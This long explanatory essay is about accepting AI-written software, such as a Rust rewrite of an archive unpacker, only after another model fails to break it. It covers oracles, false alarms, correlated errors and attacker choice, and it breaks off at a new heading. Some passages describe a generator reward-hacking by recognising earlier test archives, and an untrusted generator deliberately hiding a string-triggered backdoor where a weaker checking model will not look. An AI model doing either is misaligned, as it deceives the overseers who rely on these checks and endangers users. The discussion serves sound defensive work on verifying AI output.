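# Adversarial testing of AI-written software: what it shows when one model cannot break another's code

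## What it means to accept software because another model could not break it

In adversarial testing of AI-written software, one AI model writes a program and a second tries to make it fail. The second model works within a fixed limit on money, time, attempts or tokens (the chunks of text providers use to meter a model's work). If it finds a failure, the first model repairs the program and the attack starts over. If it finds none, the operator (whoever runs the check) accepts the program. The method requires much less than formal verification, which is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, but it also provides less assurance.

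Suppose a company has an old C program that unpacks archives, which means it reads a compressed file and writes the folders and files inside it to disk. A small mistake in C can corrupt memory, and the program has to open files from strangers. The company therefore has an AI model rewrite it in Rust, whose compiler rules out most mistakes of that kind. The old program still works, so anyone can run both versions on the same archive and compare the output.

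The *generator* is the model that writes the Rust version. The *attacker* is the model that tries to make that version fail, together with its tools, which might be a compiler, a command line and a script that generates malformed archives. A *specification* states what the software must and must not do. Here, the new program must produce the same files as the old one and never write anything outside the folder that the user picked. An *oracle* is whatever is used to judge whether an observed behaviour is wrong. In this example it is mostly the old program, since a difference between the two outputs is a sign of trouble, and a crash detector or a written rule can cover the rest. A *break* is a concrete demonstration that the software does something it must not do, or fails to do something it must. For example, it would be a break if an archive contained a file whose name begins with `../`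 and the new program wrote that file into the parent folder.

People already do work close to this. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using two AI coding tools to move the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a web browser, from C++ to Rust, about 25,000 lines in about two weeks. Kling required byte-for-byte identical output from both engines, ran them side by side while browsing the web, and asked different models to look for mistakes in the translation. Two test suites with more than 65,000 tests between them showed no regressions. But a person steered all of the work through hundreds of small prompts, and the standard for acceptance was identical output, not the reviewing models' failure to find mistakes.

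Generators can also work with far less steering. The research group Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251 on MirrorCode, a program-rewriting benchmark. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. (The toolkit is open source, so the model may have seen the original code in training.) At that speed, checking the program can easily take longer than writing it.

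### The loop, step by step

```
P = generate(task)
repeat up to R times:
    found = none
    while found is none and the attacker has spent less than B:
        x = attack(P, old program)
        if oracle(P, x) is "wrong":
            found = x
    if found is none:
        accept P and stop
    P = repair(P, found)
give up
```

P is the program, x is an input (here an archive), R is the number of rounds, and B is the *attack budget*, the limit on the attacker's effort.

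The inner loop is the attack. The attacker reads the code and guesses where it might be weak, for example on archives above four gigabytes, where a 32-bit counter overflows. It then builds an archive to test the guess and runs the code on it. The oracle line checks any break by running both programs on the same archive and comparing the results. Without that line, the loop would rely on the attacker's claims, and a model can convincingly describe a fault that doesn't exist. A reported break that isn't a real fault is a *false alarm*, and a generator that receives false alarms uses its rounds to repair code that already works.

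*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) applies the same principle to the quality of tests. One model writes a test suite, a tool plants small defects in the code, and a second model writes new tests only for the defects the suite missed. Running the tests shows whether they catch the planted defects, so no model grades another model's output. The paper adds the fair caution that deciding results mechanically does not make the rest of the measurement neutral.

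After a confirmed break, the generator gets the failing archive and changes the program. The attacker then starts again with the whole of B, because a fix for one kind of archive can break the handling of another. If the rounds run out, the operator gives up, even though the last repair, which nobody has attacked yet, may have been a good one.

This would be a familiar design if an ordinary test suite replaced the attacker. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) defines a repair loop as any workflow in which a language model generates, validates and repairs something until it is correct or the loop reaches an iteration limit. In that paper, validating code means compiling it, analysing it or running tests. The adversarial loop instead uses a search, which can adapt to the weaknesses of the particular program being tested. *ATGen* (2025) also trains the test-writing model, using reinforcement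 learning (training by reward) against a code generator that keeps supplying code that is harder to fault.

Software is *unbroken* if a given attacker found no valid break in it within a given budget. The term is meaningful only when the attacker and budget are stated.

### Why a failed search is evidence, and why the check is loose

To say that a program is correct is to make a claim about every input, which for the unpacker means every possible archive. There are 2^8192 different files of exactly one kilobyte, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. A single archive that the program unpacks incorrectly refutes the claim, and the operator can easily check it by running both programs on the archive and comparing the folders. The operator does not have to trust whoever supplied the archive or understand how they came up with it.

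This is why a model might be useful as an attacker even when nobody would rely on its opinion of the code. It can make a thousand wrong guesses and lose only the budget spent on them, and it needs to understand only enough of the program to find one fault. If the new unpacker is full of faults, a competent attacker with a decent budget should find one, so finding none is some evidence that the unpacker has few faults of the kind the attacker can find.

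The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on the attacker's *catch rate*, the share of faulty programs (or of known faults) that it exposes within its budget. An attacker that exposes 90 out of 100 programs known to be faulty has a catch rate of 90% and a *miss rate* of 10%. An attacker with a catch rate of zero finds no faults in any program, so its failure to break a program is no evidence that the program is correct.

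A break shows that the program is faulty, assuming the oracle is sound, but the absence of a break shows only that this attacker found nothing. The program may have no faults. There may be a fault in the handling of symbolic links that the attacker missed because it used its whole budget on file names, or the budget may have run out one attempt too early. The attacker may also have built an archive that triggers the fault, only for the oracle to accept the wrong output because the old program makes the same mistake. The operator sees the same result in all of these cases.

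A *loose check* can pass faulty software and reject sound software. Adversarial testing is a loose check. It passes faulty software whenever the attacker misses the fault, and it rejects sound software when the oracle counts a harmless difference between the two programs as a fault, such as different wording in an error message. A machine-checked proof is not loose in this sense, although the written specification behind it can still be wrong.

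### The acceptance rule, compared with a cryptographic claim

The exact rule is to accept program P if attacker A, within budget B, produces no input that the oracle marks as wrong. Changing the attacker, the budget or the oracle makes it a different rule, which may give a different answer about the same program. Even with all three fixed, the answer can vary from run to run, because language models usually choose their output partly at random.

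Cryptographers also state security claims in terms of an attacker and a budget. In one common form, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every adversary that runs for at most t steps breaks it with probability at most ε. With t = 2^120 and ε = 2^-40, a machine that had performed 2^60 steps a second since the Big Bang would still be within the step limit, and its chance of breaking the scheme would be below one in a trillion.

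Side by side, the two claims look like this:

- Cryptographic security: for *every* adversary A with running time at most t, the probability that A breaks the scheme is at most ε.
- An unbroken program: *this* attacker A, in this run, spending at most B, did not break P.

The cryptographic claim covers every adversary that stays within the time limit, including those nobody has thought of yet, however clever. The operator of the loop has tried one adversary. Running it again for longer gives better evidence about that adversary but does not establish that the software would withstand every other one.

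Cryptographers use proofs to justify claims about every attack. In their textbook, Katz and Lindell call for a construction to come with an exact definition of security and a rigorous proof that it meets that definition, under a stated assumption if the proof needs one. A typical assumption is that some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is hard. The main reason to believe such an assumption is that able people have tried for a long time to solve the problem and failed, so cryptography also relies on a record of failed attacks. But many schemes share a handful of assumptions that researchers across the field attack, and each failed attempt supports every scheme that relies on the same problem. A failed attack on one company's unpacker is evidence for little beyond the security of that unpacker.

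### The proposal from the ProgramBench discussion

In May 2026, during a dispute about a benchmark, someone proposed defining success as a model's failure to break a program. The benchmark, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), gives a model a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the usage documentation, and requires it to write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The model has no internet access and is limited to 1,000 steps and six hours. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, then compare its program with the original, and a task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

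None of the nine models in the paper resolved any of the tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. About a week later, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT 5.5 had become the first model to resolve a task.

Like a failed attempt to break a program, a pass on ProgramBench does not prove that the program is correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution that fails a test is definitely incorrect, while one that passes them all may still differ from the original on inputs the tests leave out. Their test suites are large, and on a sample of 100 projects they ran 79.7% of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. But tests that run a line may still try only a few of the inputs that reach it.

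The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* complained instead that hidden tests can require behaviour the model had no fair way to discover. Its extreme example is a backdoored program that behaves normally until it receives one specific string. A model that can only run the program has no reason to try that string.

As a solution, a commenter under the post suggested counting the new code as successful if a fixed language model, given both that code and the original program's code, cannot construct a test case that the new code fails. The generator would start with the full set of tests, and the two models would go back and forth until the attacker failed or the generator ran out of attempts. The commenter conceded that this is less elegant and more expensive than a fixed test suite, but expected that a relatively small model could do the attacking, since its job should be much easier than the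 generator's.

The proposal does address the unfairness. An attacker that reads the original program's source code can find the secret string and use it in a test. The generator then learns of the string and can repair its program. An attacker can also test behavior that a fixed test suite covers poorly. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, for instance, found that the tests for an animation program barely checked the animation.

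The remark about a small model is more doubtful. While the new program still has plenty of faults, finding one is surely easier than writing the program. But the verdict comes at the end of the loop, when the easy faults are gone and the attacker may be looking for one wrong branch in thousands of lines. It is not obvious that a small model can do this. A weaker attacker also makes it easier for programs to pass, and the easiest way to get every program to pass is to use a very weak one. A modest attacker is acceptable to some extent in a benchmark, which mainly ranks generators that all face the same attacker. But a company that is about to open strangers' archives with the new unpacker needs to know which faults the attacker would have missed.

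### Older roots

In August 1969, Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) gives the fuller argument, starting with a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users need every possible product to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that correctness cannot be convincingly demonstrated while the mechanism is treated as a black box, and that the only hope is to take its internal structure into account.

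The remark does not apply when the set of inputs is finite and small enough to test in full, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. Computers can now test much larger sets than they could in 1970. At a billion multiplications a second, one processor core would get through Dijkstra's 2^54 pairs in about seven months, and a thousand cores would need five hours. The 2^8192 one-kilobyte archives are still too many to try, however fast the machine.

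An attacker that reads source code can target suspicious branches instead of sampling inputs blindly. Afterwards, the operator can verify which inputs the attacker tried, but not its assessment of the rest of the code.

Several practices already make the search for counterexamples routine. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Bug bounties pay outsiders who report valid faults. Some programming contests have "hacking" rounds, which work like the ProgramBench proposal but with people instead of models. Competitors read a rival's solution and earn points for an input that breaks it.

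Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, criticized companies that offered a prize for cracking their product and treated an unclaimed prize as proof of security. In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption algorithm called FEAL published an encrypted text and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original. Nobody won, although the algorithm was badly flawed and cryptographers have broken it repeatedly by other methods. The contest rules had set what information the attackers had to work with and what counted as winning. Schneier also asked whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest provide 1,000 hours of analysis or all try the same things.

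Using an AI attacker addresses part of this criticism. The operator knows which model attacked, what it could read and how much it spent, so they don't have to wonder whether a competent attacker tried. Repetition is still a concern, because ten runs of one model may well try the same attacks.

### Two questions to keep apart

An unbroken result might help a company decide whether the software is good enough to use. In making this decision, the company assumes that the generator is trying to do the job and sometimes makes mistakes. On that assumption, the faults are accidents, probably of kinds that programmers have seen before. The operator can measure how often the attacker catches such faults and consider how much damage the missed ones could do. The software need not be perfect, because the old C program has faults too.

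Even a generator with no ill intent can undermine this reasoning through *reward hacking*, which means passing the check without doing the task it is meant to test. For example, a rewritten unpacker might recognise the archives from earlier rounds and return stored answers for them. One precaution is for the operator to use a *held-out attacker* only for the final judgement and never show its findings to the generator.

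The other question is whether checking the output is enough to justify using an untrusted generator at all. This would be very useful, because the company could take code from the most capable model available, without knowing what that model's training has put into it, and have a weaker model that it trusts check the code. But a generator that hides faults on purpose can put them where this attacker is least likely to look, so they are not a random sample of ordinary mistakes. The new unpacker might work perfectly until an archive arrives with one particular 16-byte string in its comment field, and then write a file into the folder of programs that run at startup. A random 16-byte comment has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching that string. An attacker that reads the source might notice the comparison, unless the generator has disguised it, but its catch rate on accidental faults is a poor guide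 to its chance of noticing a deliberate one. If the same attacker finds nothing on the same budget, that can therefore be a decent reason to install the unpacker when the generator is merely careless, but almost no reason when the company doubts the generator's honesty.

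## Deciding what counts as a break

In the loop above, one line of code, the oracle, decides whether an archive has broken the unpacker, so the verdict on the program can be no more reliable than that line. If the oracle misses a kind of fault, faults of that kind go undetected however good the attacker is. If it counts harmless behaviour as wrong, a persistent attacker can keep a sound program from ever passing.

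An operator can use five kinds of oracle, alone or in combination. They are listed here roughly by how much interpretation a positive result needs, from least to most.

### Crashes and memory errors

The simplest oracle is a crash detector. For the new unpacker, it would report a panic (Rust's controlled way of stopping a program that has hit an error it cannot handle) and, with a time limit, a hang. Adding a sanitizer, which stops a program when it touches memory it should not, also catches memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. An attacker can try millions of archives this way, because nobody has to write down a requirement and the main drawback is that the program runs more slowly.

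The detector misses every fault that lets the program finish normally. For example, an unpacker will pass if it writes an untrusted file into the parent folder and then exits without an error. Crash detection is also less useful for the Rust version than for the C version, because the compiler has already removed most memory errors and a larger share of the remaining faults will not cause a crash.

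### Disagreement with a reference program

The old C program is a much broader oracle, because comparing the two output folders can reveal a missing file, a truncated one or a wrong date even if nobody foresaw that kind of fault. Using it requires a second run for every archive and a decision about what to compare.

The definition of a break can be too strict. In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues count any repeatable difference in observable behaviour as an error, because they found the line between meaningful behaviour and accidents of implementation too subjective to draw for 200 programs. A company rewriting a single program can draw that line for itself. For example, if the old unpacker prints file names in the order its hash table stores them, the new one need not copy that order. Yang and colleagues also ran each test against the original program several times and discarded tests with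 inconsistent results. The loop needs the same precaution, since the old unpacker's output may vary between runs, for example in its timestamps.

The comparison can also be too lax. Yang and colleagues ran their tests on a trivially incorrect dummy program. With no quality control on the tests, some of which checked only the exit code, the dummy passed 18.5% of a task's tests on average. The figure fell to 3.7% when an automatic filter flagged weak tests for revision, and the researchers deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. An operator can make the same check in minutes with an unpacker that writes no files.

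Comparing outputs does not measure speed, memory or disk use, so a rewrite that takes an hour to unpack an archive the old program unpacked in a second would pass. The comparison also misses any fault the two programs share. Worse, if the old program follows `../` out of the folder and the new one correctly refuses, the comparison marks the new one as broken.

### Stated properties

A written rule can settle that conflict. A property is a statement that must hold for every input, such as "the unpacker never writes outside the chosen folder" or "packing a folder and unpacking it again gives back the same folder". A tester can check a property without knowing the right output, and the check can expose faults that the old program shares. In property-based testing, a person writes the property and describes the valid inputs, and a tool generates inputs to find a counterexample. Running the tests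 takes little effort, but somebody has to think of the property. Any behavior that no property covers goes unchecked. For example, an unpacker that writes nothing would still satisfy the first property above.

A model can propose properties too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, October 2025) describes an agent that reads a Python package's code and documentation, infers what should always be true, and writes and runs the tests. For example, it found that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative samples from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values, and the maintainers merged a fix. Across 100 packages, model fees came to $5.56 per bug report. But a property inferred by a model is a guess about what the programmer meant, and many of the reports were wrong.

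### Working exploits

An exploit demonstrates harm in a way few people will dispute. For the unpacker, it might be an archive that places a script in the startup folder, followed by a restart that runs the script.

In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) built a search for vulnerabilities around this standard. A model flagged 376 pieces of code in eight open-source projects. For each one, it had to reason through an attack as an outsider with a browser and no administrator's password, and show harm to someone other than the attacker. This left 190 findings. A model then wrote an exploit for each finding and a disposable environment to run it in, and 144 of the exploits worked. The whole process cost $1,461.

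A failed exploit is much weaker evidence. Of the 46 that did not work, only 14 ended in a clear negative, and the rest were inconclusive or hit errors in the test environment. Race conditions, which depend on precise timing, are hard to reproduce this way, and Korda and Evron put missing resource limits and violations of a specification outside the system's scope. The confirmations are also open to doubt, because the model that wrote each exploit also wrote the script that checked whether it worked. For the unpacker, a separate program should check the startup folder.

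Requiring a working exploit is too strict a definition of a break. Writing into the parent folder is a fault even if the attacker runs out of budget before finding a harmful use for it. Exploits are better for deciding which confirmed breaks to repair first.

### A model's judgement against a written specification

Some requirements can't be checked in any of these ways. For example, an unpacker might reasonably be required to give an error message that tells the user which file failed and why, but no simple program can decide whether a message does this. A model can decide with a single call, and it can apply any rule that can be stated in words.

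Judges often disagree. Before they cut off internet access, Yang and colleagues asked nine model judges from three families to decide, under written criteria, whether a model had cheated by looking up the original source code. For the three stronger models under review, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. In one case, a model had read the source of third-party libraries already on the machine. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. The criteria did not settle the case, and adding a sentence to them would have helped where adding a tenth judge would not.

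Judges also do much better when they have the specific rule that the code violates. It makes sense to require them to cite a sentence of the specification and an observed behaviour for every verdict, and to send the case to a person when they cannot.

### Without a reference or a specification

Suppose there were no old C program and the only instruction was a paragraph of English. The operator could still ask the generator for several unpackers, independently of one another, and run them all on the same archives. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into an estimate. Let E be the probability that a program drawn at random from the generator gives the wrong output on a randomly drawn input. Let I, the *incoherence*, be the probability that two independently drawn programs give different outputs on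 such an input. Then

I ≤ 2E, or equivalently E ≥ I/2.

If each input has one correct output, at least one of two programs is wrong whenever they disagree. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong, E + E. So if random pairs of unpackers disagree on 6% of archives, the generator's programs are wrong on at least 3% of archives on average.

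Valentin and colleagues tested this with 16 models on two sets of small Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They drew ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs exposed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. The cost of running the whole benchmark rose from about $2 with two programs per task to $44 with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of tasks exposed only from 68% to 74%.

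The bound shows that large disagreement means large error, but even perfect agreement does not show that error is small, because programs that share an error agree. If all ten unpackers follow `../`, they will put the stranger's file in the same wrong place. One model wrote all ten programs, drawing on the same training data, so shared errors are to be expected. On MBPP tasks where the ten programs never disagreed, they still gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%. More trials do not remove the problem. After 299 trials without a disagreement, each with a fresh pair of programs and a fresh input, an operator can be 95% confident that I is at most 1% and still know nothing about how large E is.

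Flaws in the benchmark may account for some of the 19%. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous, and programs may follow the same reasonable reading while the official solution follows another. Ambiguity also undermines the claim that the method gives no false positives. If an archive contains two files with the same name, one unpacker may keep the first and another the last, and an instruction that doesn't mention the case permits both. Such a disagreement is still useful because it reveals a choice that the instruction left open.

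The estimate describes the generator's average program on typical inputs, and the program awaiting acceptance may be better or worse. An attacker that searches for disagreements will expose more faults than one that draws inputs at random, but the share of the searching attacker's archives that cause disagreement no longer estimates I.

### Turning the attacker's assumptions into checks

When an attacker reads the file-writing code and moves on, it has usually assumed something, perhaps that an earlier function has already cleaned the path. The operator never learns of the assumption. Code-Augur, which Luo, Zafar and colleagues describe in *CODE-AUGUR* (2026), makes such assumptions explicit. When its agent judges a piece of code secure, it writes the assumption behind that judgement into the program as an assertion, a line that raises an alarm if a condition is false. A fuzzer then searches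 for an input that violates the assertion. If it finds one, the agent decides whether the code has a real fault or the assertion was too strict. If the assertion was too strict, the agent corrects it and the search continues.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with Little CMS, a colour-management library. One function appears to ensure that a pixel format and its colour space always have the same number of channels, but it accepts a wildcard without counting. A crafted file can therefore declare 13 channels where the colour space has one. Nothing visibly goes wrong until later, when a different part of the library reads past the end of a four-byte buffer. An assertion that the two counts match gives the fuzzer a much nearer target than the memory error.

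Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Atlantis, the system that won a US government contest in automated bug-finding. They used known vulnerabilities from that contest (AIxCC) and from a public database (OSV). With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, the results were:

| System | AIxCC, known | AIxCC, new | OSV, known | OSV, new | Mean cost per audit |
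|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 33 of 39 | 26 | 8 of 24 | 50 | $45 |
| Claude Code | 32 of 39 | 12 | 10 of 24 | 26 | $16 |
| Atlantis | 25 of 39 | 11 | 9 of 22 | 20 | $74 |

Luo and colleagues report that Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than rival systems, depending on the benchmark and the model. The 370% figure comes from a comparison with Atlantis, which ran on a cheaper model and found only ten bugs. Code-Augur did no better than Claude Code on known vulnerabilities, so its lead over that system came entirely from new ones, and it spent almost three times as much per audit. Violated assertions led to 36% of the bugs it found on AIxCC and 41% on OSV, while plain code review accounted for nearly half. Outside the benchmarks, it found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and maintainers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

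For an operator whose program hasn't been broken, the surviving assertions may be as useful as the extra bugs. They give a person a readable list of what the attacker assumed, and they stay in the code to test later repairs. But an assertion is only the agent's belief, and violating it counts as a break only if the program then does something the specification forbids.

### False alarms

How often a reported break is real depends on who reports it and how it is checked. Two more sources give relevant figures. In *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, the security company Theori used its own product to scan 28 applications that AI models wrote or rewrote. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* follows up on the 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview reported in open-source projects.

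| Source | Reports checked | Held up | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 of 984 | 28 (56%) | two of the researchers |
| Korda and Evron | 190 of 190 | 144 (76%) | running an exploit |
| Theori | 513 of 513 | 434 (85%) | re-examination by the company |
| Help Net Security | 1,900 of 23,019 | 1,726 (91%) | mostly outside security firms |

The percentages are not comparable, and most of them probably overstate the reporting system's accuracy. Maaz and colleagues drew their 50 reports from the top 80% by a model's own score, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is likely to be lower than 56%. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%. Their estimate of $9.93 per valid bug excludes the cost of human review. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes a later phase in which expert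 review took an average of an hour per bug.

Theori's scans produced 8,827 detections. Merging duplicates reduced these to 513 distinct findings, and checking removed another 79, leaving 434. Nearly all of the 95% drop therefore came from duplicates rather than false alarms. It is unclear what the checking involved, because the report describes a proof-of-concept exploit for each of the 434 findings but states in its caveats that nobody ran the findings as live exploits.

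The 1,900 reviewed Mythos findings were probably not a random sample, so the 91% may describe only the best candidates. VulnCheck, a security company, doubts a similar figure that Anthropic gave later, because Anthropic's public ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But duplicates are not false alarms, so the ledger does not settle whether the figure is right. The model was less reliable at rating severity than at finding real flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. Help Net Security describes one flaw that the model rated critical and the maintainers rated low, because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

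Many false alarms come from requirements that the attacker invents. The property-testing agent reported that a date library's `easter()` function returned days other than Sunday for some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended and resulted from how the function handles the older Julian calendar. The agent also treated a class called `LookupDict` as if it should behave like Python's ordinary dictionary, which its maintainer never intended. People find such cases hard to judge too. When two of the researchers rated the 50 reports independently, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and a current model would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but no model can check code against an intention that nobody recorded.

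A reference program filters out much of this. A commenter under *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* found that the benchmark ignores 79 of one task's tests, about a tenth of the suite, because the original program fails them. This looks more like the filter working as intended than the serious fault in the benchmark that the commenter took it for. A model had written tests for behaviour that the original did not show, and running the original exposed the mistake. Without the original, each of those tests could have counted as a break against a faithful rewrite.

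Filtering by a model's confidence is riskier. Of the 21 top-scoring reports in Maaz and colleagues' final ranking, 18 were valid. But if even half of the 984 reports were valid, an operator who read only those 21 would have missed more than 400 real bugs. Such a filter suits someone who wants to spare volunteer maintainers, but it is a poor way to decide whether to accept a program, because every real break it discards makes it easier for a faulty program to pass.

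### Requirements nobody stated

The most common flaw in Theori's study was resource exhaustion, which accounted for 93 of the 434 findings, and for 71 of the 196 in the 27 applications that models had written from scratch. Typical cases were a web service that sets no limit on requests, or a page that returns every record in the database at once. Theori hypothesises that the flaw is common because prompts rarely mention such limits. Andrew Wesie, the company's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that recognising the flaw requires knowing how many requests the system should handle or how large an uploaded file may be, and the code often doesn't specify either.

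The unpacker has the same problem. An archive of a few kilobytes can expand to many gigabytes. If the new program unpacks it until the disk is nearly full, nothing crashes, the old program produces the same files, and every file goes into the chosen folder. A search for exploits on OpenAnt's terms would not count missing limits. A model judge might call this a break, but it would have to make up the limit, and a company that unpacks scientific data may want all of the files.

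Whether such an objection is a false alarm or a real break therefore depends on a fact about the company. Theori's scanner reported resource exhaustion even without a stated limit, by applying a general expectation of what a web service should withstand, and Theori advises treating its count of severe cases as an upper bound. A better attacker does not help much, but once the operator writes "refuse any archive that expands to more than 20 gigabytes", the question becomes one of the easiest for a machine to check.

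### A checklist for the break definition

The operator should write the definition of a break before the generator starts, because afterwards it is tempting to declare that whatever the program does is correct. The examples are for the unpacker.

- **Forbidden behaviour.** List what the program must never do on any input. It must not write outside the chosen folder, whether through `../`, an absolute path or a symbolic link.
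- **Reference.** Name the exact version of the old program, what to compare and which differences to ignore. File contents, names and permissions must match, but the wording of error messages may differ.
- **Precedence.** Decide what happens when the reference breaks a written rule. The rule should win, and known faults of the old program belong in a list that the oracle consults.
- **Limits.** Put numbers on time, memory, disk space, file count and the depth of archives within archives, and say what the program must do when it reaches one.
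- **Bad input.** Say what should happen to a damaged archive. A clear error and no leftover files might be the rule, and the definition should state whether a panic counts as a break.
- **The adversary's powers.** State what a hostile user controls. Here it is every byte of the archive, but not the command-line options or the destination folder.
- **Open decisions.** Generate a few throwaway programs from the draft specification and see where they disagree. Each disagreement is either a fault or a question that the specification should answer.
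- **Evidence.** Require each report to include the archive, the command, the observed behaviour and the rule it violates, and have a script reproduce it on a clean machine before the generator sees it.
- **Oracle test.** Run the old program against itself, which should pass apart from its listed faults, and then an unpacker that writes nothing, which should fail.
- **Reports without a rule.** Send these to a named person, who either rejects the report or adds a rule. A new rule applies from then on, and the attack starts again with its full budget.

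## Choosing the attacker and measuring what it misses

After writing down what counts as a break, the operator has to choose an attacker. The attacker can be the same model as the generator or a different one, start a new conversation or continue the generator's, and read the source code or only run the program. Each choice changes which faults the attacker misses. The operator also has to measure how many it misses, because failing to break an unpacker is weak evidence that it works unless the operator knows what the attacker would have found in a faulty one.

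### When the attacker repeats the generator's mistake

A ZIP archive records each file's size twice, once in a header next to the file's data and again in a directory at the end of the archive. Suppose the generator writes an unpacker that reads only the first, on the assumption that the two always agree. An attacker working from the same assumption will never build an archive in which they differ, however many tests it runs. This is *correlated error*. The attacker tends to miss the faults that the generator tends to make, so its catch rate on faults in general overstates how well it catches the generator's.

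The old C program would expose the fault if anyone ran such an archive through both versions, so the shared misunderstanding affects only what the attacker tries. If the oracle is a model's judgement instead, the same misunderstanding can also produce a wrong verdict when the attacker happens to try the right archive.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One proposal for making software very reliable was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version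 had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. Although the students had not copied from each other, they had found the same parts of the problem hard, and some had made equivalent mistakes there, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they can differ at the limited precision that the specification required.

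Two copies of one language model have much more in common than two students, and even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors that models and people make on competitive programming problems. The models' errors clustered tightly, while the human ones varied widely. Solutions written by models easily passed tests written by models. On problems from AtCoder, a contest site that used to publish its official tests, the solutions did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones. The models came from the DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are weak by current standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but it isn't clear that the remaining ones are any less alike.

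More copies of the same attacker do not solve this. PentesterLab (2026), summarising Anthropic's research on multi-agent systems, warns that agents tend to agree too readily, often fail to share important evidence and can all repeat the same error.

### What a model misses in its own code

The simplest arrangement is to have the model that wrote the code attack it. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports a similar test. Across 3,000 trials, five frontier models wrote code for ten tasks, each of which invites a well-known failure in production, and then reviewed their own work. They caught the critical failure 13% of the time in an open-ended review, and 100% of the time when the question described the circumstances in which the code would fail.

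One task was a function that retries a failed request after waiting one second, then two, then four. If a server goes down briefly, all of its clients wait for the same intervals, retry together and overload it again. The usual fix is to randomise the waits slightly. In open review, the models described the logic as sound. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called at once, they explained the failure and recommended the fix. Another function loaded an entire database table into memory, but the review wrongly praised it for not doing so.

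A question about 1,000 simultaneous clients reveals most of the answer, and someone had to know to ask it. The 100% figure therefore doesn't estimate what a well-prompted attacker would find. A model that confidently diagnoses a bug when asked a leading question may well do the same when the code is fine, so the oracle still has to confirm the result.

Still, the gap suggests an easy improvement for the unpacker. The operator can give the attacker one rule at a time from the break definition and ask it to violate that rule, for example by making the program write outside the chosen folder through a symbolic link or exceed the 20-gigabyte limit, rather than asking it to find problems in general. The attacker would still have to find faults that violate an unwritten rule without being told what to look for, as with the 13%.

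A different model would sometimes have done better. OpenAI's Codex-5.3 caught the retry problem in 63% of its open reviews and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in only 4%, but Opus 4.6 was the best of the five models at thread safety, at 99%. Using both would cover some of each other's gaps. It would not have helped with a task scheduler that runs every job twice when a company deploys two copies of it. Four of the models never caught that failure in open review, and the fifth caught it 8% of the time. Vagabond Research found that models were worst at failures that depend on how people deploy the code, because nothing in the code looks wrong. An unpacker might fail this way if two copies wrote to the same folder at once.

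A second model is therefore worth having, preferably from another company, but the operator cannot multiply the two miss rates as if the misses were independent. If each model misses 20% of faults, the pair misses 4% if the misses are independent and 20% if both models miss the same faults.

### Telling the attacker how to test

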